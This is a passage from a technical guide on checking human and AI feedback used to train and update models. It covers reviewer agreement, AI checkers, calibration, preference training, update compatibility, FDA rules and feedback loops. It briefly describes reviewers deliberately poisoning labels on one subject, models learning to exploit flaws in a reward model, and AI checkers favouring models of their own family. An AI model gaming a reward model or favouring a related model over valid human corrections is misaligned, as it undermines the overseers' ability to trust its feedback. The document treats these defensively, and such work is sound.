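These reviews checked the tasks, and separate experts judged the models' work on 220 of them. They compared unlabelled pieces of work by people and models and said which was better, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. Two experts who judged the same piece agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Even experienced professionals with plenty of time often disagree, so one expert's verdict is an unreliable reference answer for this kind of work.

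In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a person's. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. They used these ratings to study how serious the failures were. Using them to correct the results would introduce a bias, because rechecking only the model's losses can raise its score but can't reveal undeserved wins. The same bias arises when a company lets agents appeal against rejected corrections but never re-examines accepted ones.

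### AI checkers

An AI model can read every verdict and correction for much less than a second person would cost, and both Airbnb's pilot and OpenAI's work on CriticGPT used one to check people's feedback. The model is good at spotting contradictions and, if it has the source, at comparing text with it.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured how much access to source documents helps AI judges decide whether claims match those documents. It tested three judges, the most expensive costing 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Guessing would score 0.5.

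In one case, a system retrieved three passages about building a second floor on a house and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it identified one that gave a price per square foot. Likewise, a checker for refund corrections needs the policy and the booking as well as the old and new replies.

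The checker doesn't need the whole policy manual. In one of the paper's tests, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. Requiring a numbered citation for each complaint also cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer. Supplying a reference answer is riskier. It helped with questions that had one right answer, but on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of having the article. An approved reply might therefore help a checker verify the refund amount but lead it to reject a reply that differs only in wording.

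Using feedback from a badly informed checker can be worse than using none. When a model revised its answers using complaints from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told only to revise, the share rose to 87%. This experiment revised the model's answers without training the model, but a team that lets such a judge overrule its reviewers would be training on the same kind of complaint.

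AI checkers may also favour models like themselves. GDPval's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the experts' 71% agreement with one another. It agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models. When the checker and the model under review come from the same family, the checker may favour the model's answer over a reviewer's valid correction. It is safer for the AI to flag the conflict and a person to decide it.

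### Comparing verdicts with later outcomes

Some verdicts can later be checked against what actually happened. For example, a finance audit may find that a refund was overpaid, or a biopsy may show whether a radiologist was right. Outcomes can show that everyone was wrong, including the experts and the AI checker, and they don't depend on how anyone interprets the guidelines.

Outcomes arrive late, however, and often only for some cases. If the agent blocks a reply, no one learns how the guest would have reacted to it, which is the selective-labels problem again. Outcomes can also mislead a team about whether a verdict was right. A guest who received $400 instead of $200 may leave a glowing review, and a guest who was correctly refused may complain. The most useful outcomes record what the reviewer was meant to judge, such as the audited amount, rather than a general measure like satisfaction.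 If no such outcome exists, a team can create one, as airports do with covert tests.

### Disagreement that isn't error

Every check so far assumes that each item has one correct verdict, but the rules don't always supply one. In Zavattari and colleagues' study, the remaining disagreements all involved an agent that asked a clarifying question but offered a nonexistent option. The rules covered whether the agent should have asked, but not bad questions, so fixing the problem would take a new rule rather than retraining.

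In other cases, people understand the rules and the facts and still disagree. Two agents may agree that a reply is accurate but disagree about whether its tone is friendly or flippant. GDPval's experts often weighed style and appearance along with accuracy, so some of their disagreement was probably of this kind.

To tell these cases apart, a team can ask both reviewers to look again and give a reason. If one of them changes their verdict, the original verdict was probably a slip. If they cite different readings of a rule, whoever owns the rule should clarify it, and the team should then review the affected items again. If they agree on the rule and the facts but weigh them differently, the team should record both views.

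Reducing reviewers' differing opinions to a single verdict discards information. If 60 of 100 reviewers find a joke acceptable and 40 find it offensive, a majority vote records it as acceptable, just as if all 100 had agreed. If most of the 40 belong to the group that the joke is about, the result doesn't show that either. Dawid and Skene's method can make this worse, because it assigns high error rates to reviewers who consistently disagree with the majority and gives their verdicts less weight. One alternative is to train the model to predict the share of people who would object, and let the organisation decide openly how many objections are too many.

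### Reviewers who paste in AI answers

Reviewers can also hand the work to a chatbot, in which case the organisation pays for human judgement but gets another model's. The first estimate of how many do this came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which looked for AI-written text in summaries by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimate as 30 to 40% of workers.

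More recent figures suggest that the practice is still common. In a survey described by Stanford's business school, nearly a third of about 800 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, said they had used AI for some of their survey answers. They had been promised that admitting it wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, nine of whom used AI to fill in part of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, most often to evaluate model outputs, 44 had seen workers use AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed it.

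These figures concern written answers by online workers, and the rate among trained employees could be quite different. A verdict copied from an AI model is also harder to recognise than a copied paragraph. The 44 researchers relied most on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of them. A click on "acceptable" has no writing style, and a fast click may come from a quick reader. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell people's own text from AI-assisted text.

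The other checks may not help much against reviewers who use chatbots, because AI answers can pass standard quality checks, including known-answer items that an AI finds easy. Two reviewers who consult the same chatbot will agree, which raises kappa and leads Dawid and Skene's method to rate both as accurate. A team could plant items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and look for reviewers who make the same unusual mistakes.

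Precautions against AI use are imperfect too. Warnings were the most common in the survey, but their effect is hard to measure and they may give some workers the idea of using it. Blocking copy and paste slows cheating but doesn't stop it. For feedback that has to be human, a team may do better to use known reviewers, pay them for the time the work takes and make it safe to admit using AI. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned of AI use because workers told them. AI answers are easy to set aside if they are labelled, but six of the 44 had left suspect answers in their data unlabelled.

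### Careless and hostile reviewers

Carelessness is the easier of the two to find. A reviewer who guesses between two answers has only about a 5% chance of getting at least eight of ten known-answer items right. The team should score faulty and sound items separately, because someone who approves everything may pass on a combined score. Very short review times can also be a warning, though some reviewers are just quick. A single low score is weak evidence because the intervals are so wide, and is a better reason to give a reviewer more test items than to dismiss the reviewer.

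A hostile reviewer may do careful work on almost every item. For example, a moderator might judge fairly except on posts about one company, which make up 2% of the queue. Fifty known-answer items would include about one such post, and the moderator's overall accuracy could fall by at most two percentage points. Dawid and Skene's method would also miss the pattern, because it estimates one catch rate and one false-alarm rate for each reviewer across all subjects.

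Teams can make deliberate sabotage by reviewers harder by assigning items at random, so that reviewers can't choose their targets, and by comparing each reviewer's verdicts with other people's on the same subject. Pairing reviewers at random also makes it harder for accomplices to confirm each other's verdicts. Teams can also cap each person's share of the training data on any subject, which limits the damage from a reviewer the checks miss.

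## Updating the model or its filter and testing the update

Once feedback has passed these checks, engineers can use it to change the filter, the documents the model consults or the model itself. The right change depends on the cause of the fault. If the draft offered $400 because nobody had added the current refund policy to the collection, adding the policy will fix the problem and retraining the model won't. It also depends on the form of the feedback. A thousand rejections are useful for adjusting a filter, but they contain no better replies for the model to imitate.

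### Verdicts and the filter's threshold

A filter gives each output a score, and engineers choose the score at which it starts blocking. Suppose that missing a harmful output costs 20 times as much as blocking a sound one. If an output has probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of 20p and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when:

20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8%

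The filter should therefore block an output that is 94% likely to be fine.

This rule needs a true probability, and a filter's raw score often isn't one. To find out what the scores mean, the team can have reviewers judge a random sample of outputs and calculate the share that is harmful at each level of score. This is called calibration. With 10,000 outputs, the result might look like this:

| Filter's score | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful |
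|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The share of harmful outputs exceeds 4.8% at scores of 0.4 and above, so the filter should block those outputs. It would then block 310 sound outputs and miss 21 harmful ones. If each miss counts as much as 20 wrongly blocked outputs, the weighted error total would be 310 + 20 × 21 = 730, compared with 900 at a threshold of 0.6 and 1,078 at 0.2.

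Reviewers' false alarms can ruin this calculation. The reviewer in the earlier table, who wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, would push every group above 4.8%, so the filter would block everything. The team needs adjudicated labels, or at least a second review of each output marked as harmful.

Many filters can also escalate an output to a person. Suppose a review costs 0.3 times as much as a wrongful block. If reviewers never made mistakes, it would be worth escalating any output with a probability of harm between 1.5% and 70%. With the reviewer in the earlier table, the expected cost of a review includes the reviewer's own errors:

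0.3 + 20 × 0.3p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.35 + 5.95p

This is lower than both the cost of passing and the cost of blocking only when p is between about 2.5% and 9.4%. Less reliable reviewers should therefore get fewer cases, and the filter should decide more cases without review.

Calibration can't change how the filter ranks outputs. If the filter scores a harmless joke above a real threat, no threshold will separate them correctly, and the team has to retrain the filter on reviewers' verdicts. The team must then calibrate it again, because a score of 0.4 from the new filter may correspond to a different probability of harm. If 40% of the training examples were harmful but only 1% of real outputs are, the new scores will probably be far too high. The calibration sample should therefore be a random sample of real outputs or be weighted to match them.

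### Corrections as examples

Corrections can serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Engineers give the model the guest's question, the documents from the search and the corrected reply, and adjust the model to make that reply more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and the training minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the corrected reply | question, documents and earlier tokens)

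Every token normally counts equally in training. If the agent changed only "$400" to "$200" in a reply of 100 tokens, nearly all of the training signal comes from text the model wrote. Engineers can give the changed part more weight, or train the model to prefer the corrected version over the original. They also need corrections that cover many different amounts and policies. Otherwise the model may learn to write "$200" more often without getting better at reading the policy.

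Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned with methods that train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which takes less computing power.

### Preferences

Engineers can use preferences to train a separate reward model, which then guides the main model, or to train the main model directly. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each reply a reward, r, and turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

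P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give each reply a 50% probability of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the reply with the higher reward a 73% probability, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Suppose the reward model gives the $400 reply a reward of 1 and the $200 reply a reward of 0, but the agent prefers the $200 reply. The formula gives that choice a probability of 27%, so training raises the reward of the $200 reply and lowers the reward of the $400 reply.

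The main model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without this penalty, the model may learn to write replies that score highly because of a flaw in the reward model.

The probability in the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether either reply is good enough to send.

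Direct preference optimisation, which researchers introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It calculates a reward from how much training has changed the probability of a reply:

implied reward = β × log(new model's probability of the reply ÷ original model's probability of the reply)

Here β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Engineers put these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the model until the formula gives reviewers' choices a high probability. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred reply ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The rewards are then 0.23 and −0.23, and the formula gives the reviewer's choice a probability of 61%. For a reply of 100 tokens, a tenfold increase amounts to raising each token's probability by only about 2.3% on average.

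This method also depends only on a difference, so it can make both replies less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Zhao and colleagues used a related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred reply with a comparison of the two:

loss = fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply − λ × log(1 ÷ (1 + odds of the rejected reply ÷ odds of the preferred reply))

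The odds of a reply are its probability divided by one minus that probability, where the probability is averaged per token so that long replies aren't at a disadvantage. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. The fine-tuning part keeps the preferred reply probable, and engineers don't need to run a copy of the original model during training.

Direct methods are simpler, but a reward model can also score replies that nobody has compared. Airbnb trained one on experts' preferences and used it to test updates. Its scores matched the experts' preferences about 80% of the time.

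### Notes of missing information

If an agent notes that the policy for long stays was missing from the search results, someone first has to find out whether it exists. If staff follow a policy that nobody has written down, someone has to write it and get it approved. Once it is in the collection, the model can use it without retraining. The team should also remove any policy that the new one replaces, or the search may keep finding both.

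If the document was there but the search missed it, the note can train the search model. Airbnb's search model turns each question and passage into a list of 1,024 numbers and finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. In training, it learns to place a question closer to passages that agents supplied or rated relevant, and further from those they rated irrelevant. Random passages serve as easier negative examples. The ranking model learns to label each passage as relevant or not, and the probability it gives to "relevant" is the passage's score.

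### Results of Airbnb's pilot

The 40 agents in Airbnb's pilot annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each. They answered messages that needed a reply within hours, not live chats, and Zhao and colleagues report that they stayed about as productive as colleagues who didn't annotate. The team compared models trained on these annotations with the original models and with models trained on annotations from the old, three-month process:

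| Measure | Original | Old process | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's reply 60% of the time and the original's 33%. Citations improved by more than a third but were still far from the ones people chose. If the model cites two documents and a person cites three, sharing just one gives an overlap of 0.25.

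Much of the pilot's advantage seems to have come from the AI filter that discarded some of the examples before training. Without it, the search found 67.0% of relevant documents, 39.4% of the top eight results were relevant, and the citation overlap was 0.112, all the same as under the old process. Helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. Discarding a third of the reply model's examples therefore improved the replies' citations without visibly harming the replies.

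The best training data also differed between models. The search model did best when its data included annotations that the checkers disputed, while the ranking model did best with only the annotations that agents and checkers agreed on. The reply model needed agents' adoption decisions as well as their preferences to improve both helpfulness and citations.

Training on a mix of old and new annotations worked better than training on new ones alone. It raised the share of relevant documents in the top eight by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones. Training only on new data can make a model forget what it learned before, but the gain on recent cases suggests that the old examples also helped with current work. The team used equal parts old and new for the reply model, and one part old to two parts new for the ranking model.

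The gains may be smaller for stronger models. When the team repeated the training on Meta's Llama models, helpfulness rose from 0.37 to 0.64 for a version with 3 billion parameters but only from 0.63 to 0.64 for one with 70 billion. Citation overlap still improved for the larger model, from 0.105 to 0.122.

These results all come from Airbnb's test of its own system, and some of the measures favour the new models. The test cases came from the pilot's annotations, which may give an advantage to models trained on the same kind of annotations. Part of the helpfulness score came from Airbnb's reward model, so training on preferences could raise the score without helping customers as much as the score suggests.

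The pilot also measured annotation quality by whether the annotation matched the agent's message to the customer. An agent who misunderstood the refund policy could make the same mistake in both and get a perfect score. The 4.5% rise in adoption could mean the drafts had improved, agents trusted them more, or both. Without a test of the agents' unaided skill, nobody can tell whether they became better or worse at catching the model's mistakes.

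### Testing on a fixed set of cases

The basic release test uses a fixed set of cases with adjudicated labels. Because every version is tested on the same cases, a better score can't come from an easier week of messages. Engineers have to keep these cases, and any other cases from the same conversations, out of the training data, or the model may score well by memorizing them. They should also use a separate set to choose between candidates, because if they try 20 versions on the release test and release the best, part of its lead will be luck.

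A fixed test set eventually becomes outdated. If the refund policy changes in June, some answers from May will be wrong. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested each version of a medical model on a fixed group of patients and on the next group to arrive. The fixed group shows whether the model has changed, and the new group shows how well it handles current patients.

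The old and new versions should handle the same cases, so that the team can see where they differ. Suppose that accuracy rises from 90% to 93% on 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The gain of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 4.9 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 cases for each version, the interval would widen to about 0.6 to 5.4 points.

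The team can also read the 30 cases that the update broke. If the update fixed 60 clumsy sentences but introduced 30 overpayments, the team would be wrong to release it, even though accuracy rose. A team should therefore set a minimum standard for each serious kind of fault, with enough test cases to measure it.

### Trials, staged release and rollback

After the fixed test, the new version can run on real cases alongside the old one without anyone acting on its outputs. Engineers call this a shadow test, and it compares filters efficiently. Suppose the old filter flags 1,000 outputs a day and the new one flags 900, with 800 flagged by both. Reviewers can tell which filter is better by judging just the 300 outputs that only one filter flagged.

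Drafted replies are harder to compare. A team might check which version's draft is closer to the message the agent sent, but the agent wrote that message after seeing the old version's draft, so the comparison favours the old version. It is fairer to have reviewers work out the refund themselves, then show them both drafts in random order without saying which version wrote each.

A staged release can show how agents and guests react to the new version, which a shadow test can't. The team uses the new version in a small random share of conversations, such as 1%, and increases the share in steps if the results are good. Rare faults can take a while to appear. At 100,000 outputs a day, a 1% release produces 1,000. A fault that affects 1 in 10,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once on the first day and a 63% chance over ten days, and someone still has to notice it. The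 team should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because people can easily excuse a bad result once they have seen it.

If the update goes wrong, the team can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT. This requires saved copies of the old model and its instructions, filter, threshold and documents. The old threshold is needed because one that suits the new filter may block far too much with the old filter. A rollback won't recover refunds the company has already overpaid. The team also needs to label any feedback on the withdrawn version so that nobody trains on it by accident.

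### Backward compatibility

Reviewers learn where a model tends to make mistakes and check those cases more carefully. An update can make this knowledge out of date, even if the new version is more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of an update's compatibility with users' earlier experience. Their measure is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right:

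compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right = 870 ÷ 900 = 96.7%

Accuracy figures alone don't show how many previously correct cases an update gets wrong. If accuracy on 1,000 cases rises from 90% to 93%, anywhere from none to 70 of the cases that were right before could now be wrong.

An update that reduces a model's total errors can still let more of them reach customers if it breaks cases the old model got right, because reviewers don't expect errors there. Suppose that agents catch 80% of errors where they expect the old model to fail, but only 20% where it has always been right. With the old model, they miss 20 of 100 errors. The update leaves 40 of those errors and adds 30 new ones, and the agents miss 8 of the old and 24 of the new. Total errors fall from 100 to 70, but the number that reach customers rises from 20 to 32. Once the agents learn the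 new pattern and catch 80% of all errors again, that number will fall to 14.

Bansal and colleagues found that standard training didn't produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. They proposed penalizing new errors during training, so engineers can choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* found that retraining can break cases even when the data stay the same, because training is partly random. Large, noisy datasets often reduced compatibility while increasing accuracy, and the broken cases followed the pattern of the noise. So if reviewers' mistakes are concentrated in long-stay bookings, an update trained on their feedback may break replies about those bookings in particular.

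Changing a threshold can also make an update look incompatible. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example of two models that both rank patients perfectly by risk. For these models, Bansal and colleagues' compatibility measure is 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the new model's threshold.

Ötleş and colleagues instead compare pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. In another of their examples, the old model ranked 26 of 30 pairs correctly, and the new model ranked 25 of those 26 correctly. When training included this measure, updates to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care scored 0.019 higher for compatibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, without a significant loss of accuracy.

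*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) uses the term "update opacity" for when users can't understand how or why an update changed a model. A doctor might get one diagnosis for a patient in March and, after an update, a different one for an identical patient in April. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily the right one. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both could get different answers on the same day.

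Hatherley notes that teams usually recover their accuracy as people learn how the new version behaves, but that patients could be harmed in the meantime. Regular reports on the model's performance and explanations that compare the two versions could help, though Hatherley argues that each has limitations or risks. A simple first step would be to show reviewers some of the 30 broken cases before the release.

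### Unstable updates in medicine

Bilionis and colleagues studied ways to update a model that predicts which weeks will bring repeated, severe high blood sugar in young people with type 1 diabetes. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people and divided each of four datasets into six periods. After each period, they retrained the model on all past data, on a random sample of that data, or on only the newest data, or they left the model unchanged.

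They measured how often the model scored a high-risk week above a low-risk one, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining on all past data or a sample of it gave about 65%. Retraining on only the newest data gave about 61%, roughly the same as never updating. This fits Airbnb's finding that old examples remain useful. Using only the newest data also led to larger gaps in catch rate by age, income and education than using all past data, but a smaller gap between the sexes.

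Up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one update to the next. At least one prediction flipped for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, but there were so few participants that this difference comes from only a few people.

The team also had the model withhold predictions for patients who were unlike those in its training data, and leave those cases to clinicians. In several datasets, many of these patients had unstable predictions, so the method found cases that needed a person's attention. But it withheld predictions more often for lower-income families, who would get less help from the model.

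An update can also improve results overall while failing one group badly. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update on 78,475 visits to an emergency department. The model flags the 20% of patients most likely to need admission to hospital. The update added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had three hours after they arrived. The table shows what share of the patients who were later admitted each version flagged:

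| Patients later admitted | Retrained on the old inputs | With lab results added | With lab results and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| With lab results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without lab results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

In a typical test set, about 889 patients without lab results needed admission. After the update, the number of them flagged fell from 167 to 38, mainly because the model had learned, correctly, that untested patients are at lower risk on average. Its probabilities for untested patients became more accurate, but it was no better at identifying which of them were seriously ill, and tested patients displaced untested ones on the list.

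Separate thresholds for patients with and without lab results fixed most of the problem. They left the update's scores unchanged but restored untested patients' previous share of the list. At a second hospital, the share of untested admitted patients who were flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9% after the update, and separate thresholds brought it back to 22.4%. The method catches slightly fewer patients overall, so a hospital has to decide whether distributing misses more fairly is worth the additional misses. It also didn't help everyone equally. At the first hospital, it flagged 11.7% of untested admitted Black patients, compared with 14.2% under ordinary retraining.

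Training for compatibility was less effective. It raised the flagged share of untested admitted patients to only 11.3% and fixed fewer of the old model's errors. Siddappa and colleagues note that an exact copy of the old model would be perfectly compatible and fix nothing, so teams should report both the cases an update breaks and the cases it fixes. Their study used past records, so it can't show whether clinicians would have noticed the patients who dropped off the list. A support filter could have the same problem if it gained access to booking histories that only some guests have.

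### US rules on pre-approved changes

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change an approved product. A manufacturer that retrains its model every few months could therefore need a new application each time. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, changes consistent with it need no further application.

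The original device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak model approved by promising to improve it later. The law also allows the government to set performance requirements for the changed versions, and to require notification if the device doesn't work as intended. Manufacturers can bring some devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. They must compare the new device with the version of the existing one that the FDA originally approved or cleared, not one that has since changed under a plan.

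FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 version, which it replaced, divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that meets the law. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a change outside the plan can still require a new submission.

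For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a model each year on adjudicated labels, as long as the model's catch rate on a fixed test set stays above 90% and its false-alarm rate stays below 10%. Adding laboratory results, as in Siddappa and colleagues' simulation, would probably need a new submission unless the plan had described it. The simulation shows why a plan should also set limits for separate groups of patients, because an update could meet both overall limits while missing most of the untested patients who need admission.

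Bilionis and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that makers reported retraining few approved AI devices after release. Generative AI raises further difficulties because the same model can produce many kinds of output. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for advice on assessing their risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments with competing recommendations, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

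## When reviewers' errors are trained back into the model

If an agent glances at the $400 draft and sends it, the log records an approved reply with the wrong refund. Training on that log teaches the model to repeat its mistake. Feedback is contaminated when a model has influenced it and a team then uses it to train or test that model. The most obvious cause is reviewers deferring to the model. Staff can also act on a prediction and so change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. Training can also teach a model to produce whatever reviewers approve, including errors they can't see.

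### When reviewers defer to the model

The effect is easiest to calculate for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 posts into harmful and acceptable and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers see each decision and either keep it or overturn it, and the result becomes the label for training. They wrongly overturn 1% of the 900 correct decisions, which is 9. The rest depends on how many of the 100 errors they catch:

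| | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overturned | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong decisions kept | 40 | 80 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong labels | 49 (4.9%) | 89 (8.9%) |
| Errors the model appears to make | 69 (6.9%) | 29 (2.9%) |

The less careful reviewers produce nearly twice as many wrong labels, but they make the model look more than twice as accurate. If e is the model's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate and f their false-alarm rate, then:

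share of wrong labels = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

apparent error rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

A worse model can therefore look like an improvement. If an update raises the true error rate from 10% to 15%, while reviewers grow more trusting and catch only 20% of errors instead of 60%, the apparent error rate falls from 6.9% to 3.9%.

The correction for reviewers' mistakes used earlier to estimate what a filter missed recovers the true error rate of 10% in both columns of the table. But it requires knowing the reviewers' catch rate when they can see the model's decision. A team that assumed a catch rate of 60% when it was really 20% would estimate an error rate of 3.2%. The correction also gives only a total, so the team still wouldn't know which labels were wrong.

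Labels that include reviewers' errors can still improve a model. In the left-hand column, 4.9% of the labels are wrong, compared with 10% of the model's own decisions, so a model that learned to reproduce the labels would about halve its errors. The labels are better than the model as long as reviewers overturn more wrong decisions than correct ones. Rejections become less reliable as the model improves, and if it made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewers would leave about 14 wrong labels.

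Wrong labels also do more harm when reviewers miss the model's errors than when they accidentally overturn its correct decisions. Accidental overturns are scattered, so a large dataset partly averages them out, but missed errors follow the model's own pattern. If a model always misreads the same slang and reviewers don't correct it, the labels will repeat the misreading, and collecting more of them won't help.

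### Whether the errors grow

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated many rounds of this process with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. Their model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death, doctors might believe it and give the patient palliative care instead of treatment. If the patient then dies, the record makes the prediction look correct. In the simulation, each false alarm was recorded as a death in the training data with a probability that represented doctors' trust in the model. The same calculation applies when a reviewer keeps a model's wrong decision.

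At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted it, this share kept rising as the team updated the model. A common measure of accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, did not reveal the problem. For one type of model, this measure stayed flat because the order of the patients hardly changed, even as more of them crossed the threshold for predicting death. For another type, a model trained on records up to 1997 and never updated ranked patients better than one the team kept updating with contaminated records.

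Errors grew more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only part of the time. Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as it raised more false alarms on its original, clean training data. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold kept rising. The higher threshold reduced false alarms on the old data, so the simulated doctors trusted the model more while it got worse on new patients. The experiment tested the effects of different levels of trust, but it included no real doctors and so did not measure how much they trust such models.

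In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions that slow the growth. They mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. Frequent updates did significantly more damage than rare ones when the team discarded older records, but no more when it retrained on everything collected so far. Once false alarms were common, large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Standard techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely reduced the damage considerably.

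Partial correction by people was surprisingly effective. Adam and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of false alarms that became labels: correcting a random half of them, and raising the model's threshold. The model deteriorated less with random corrections. Raising the threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random corrections also remove some that the model makes with high confidence. Real reviewers may do worse, since they don't choose errors at random and may defer to the model most when its confidence seems high.

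The wrong labels are hard to find afterwards. On a small set of credit records, none of the three methods that Adam and colleagues tried picked them out better than chance. A shadow test can't reveal the problem either, because nobody acts on the new model's outputs.

Errors don't have to grow forever, though. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a dataset that gains m labels from people and k labels from the current model in each round, after which the team retrains on everything. They tracked a bias, such as the share of replies that overpay a refund, and asked how far it could drift from the share in people's own work. If one round of training adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, the drift has a limit:

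maximum drift = δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Suppose that 80% of the labels come from the model and the rest from people, whose labels have no drift, and that each round of training adds one percentage point of drift. Once the drift settles at a level b, the training data contains 0.8b. Training adds one point, so b = 0.8b + 1, which gives b = 5 points. If half of the labels come from people, the limit is 2 points. If only 5% do, it is 20 points, and with no new labels from people, the drift grows without limit.

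When feedback is contaminated, a verdict from a reviewer who simply accepts the model's answer should be counted as one of the model's labels, even though a person entered it. The formula also assumes that people and the model label the same mix of cases, so it doesn't hold if a team gives people only the easy ones.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments gave both stable and unstable results. In the stable case, they retrained an image classifier for 90 rounds on a collection in which half of the images were of dogs. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3% when it supplied half. The classifier also became more accurate overall because it had more data.

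The unstable case used photographs of activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the people in the original labels were female. The first model labelled 90% of the people female, so one round of training added about 20 points. The formula allowed a drift of up to 100 points. After 16 rounds the share had reached 97%, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. A steady supply of human labels therefore gives little protection if each round of training adds a large bias.

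A language model exceeded the predicted limit in a test of repetitive text. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, but later models could add more bias than the first. A team that relies on the formula should measure the bias again after every update.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

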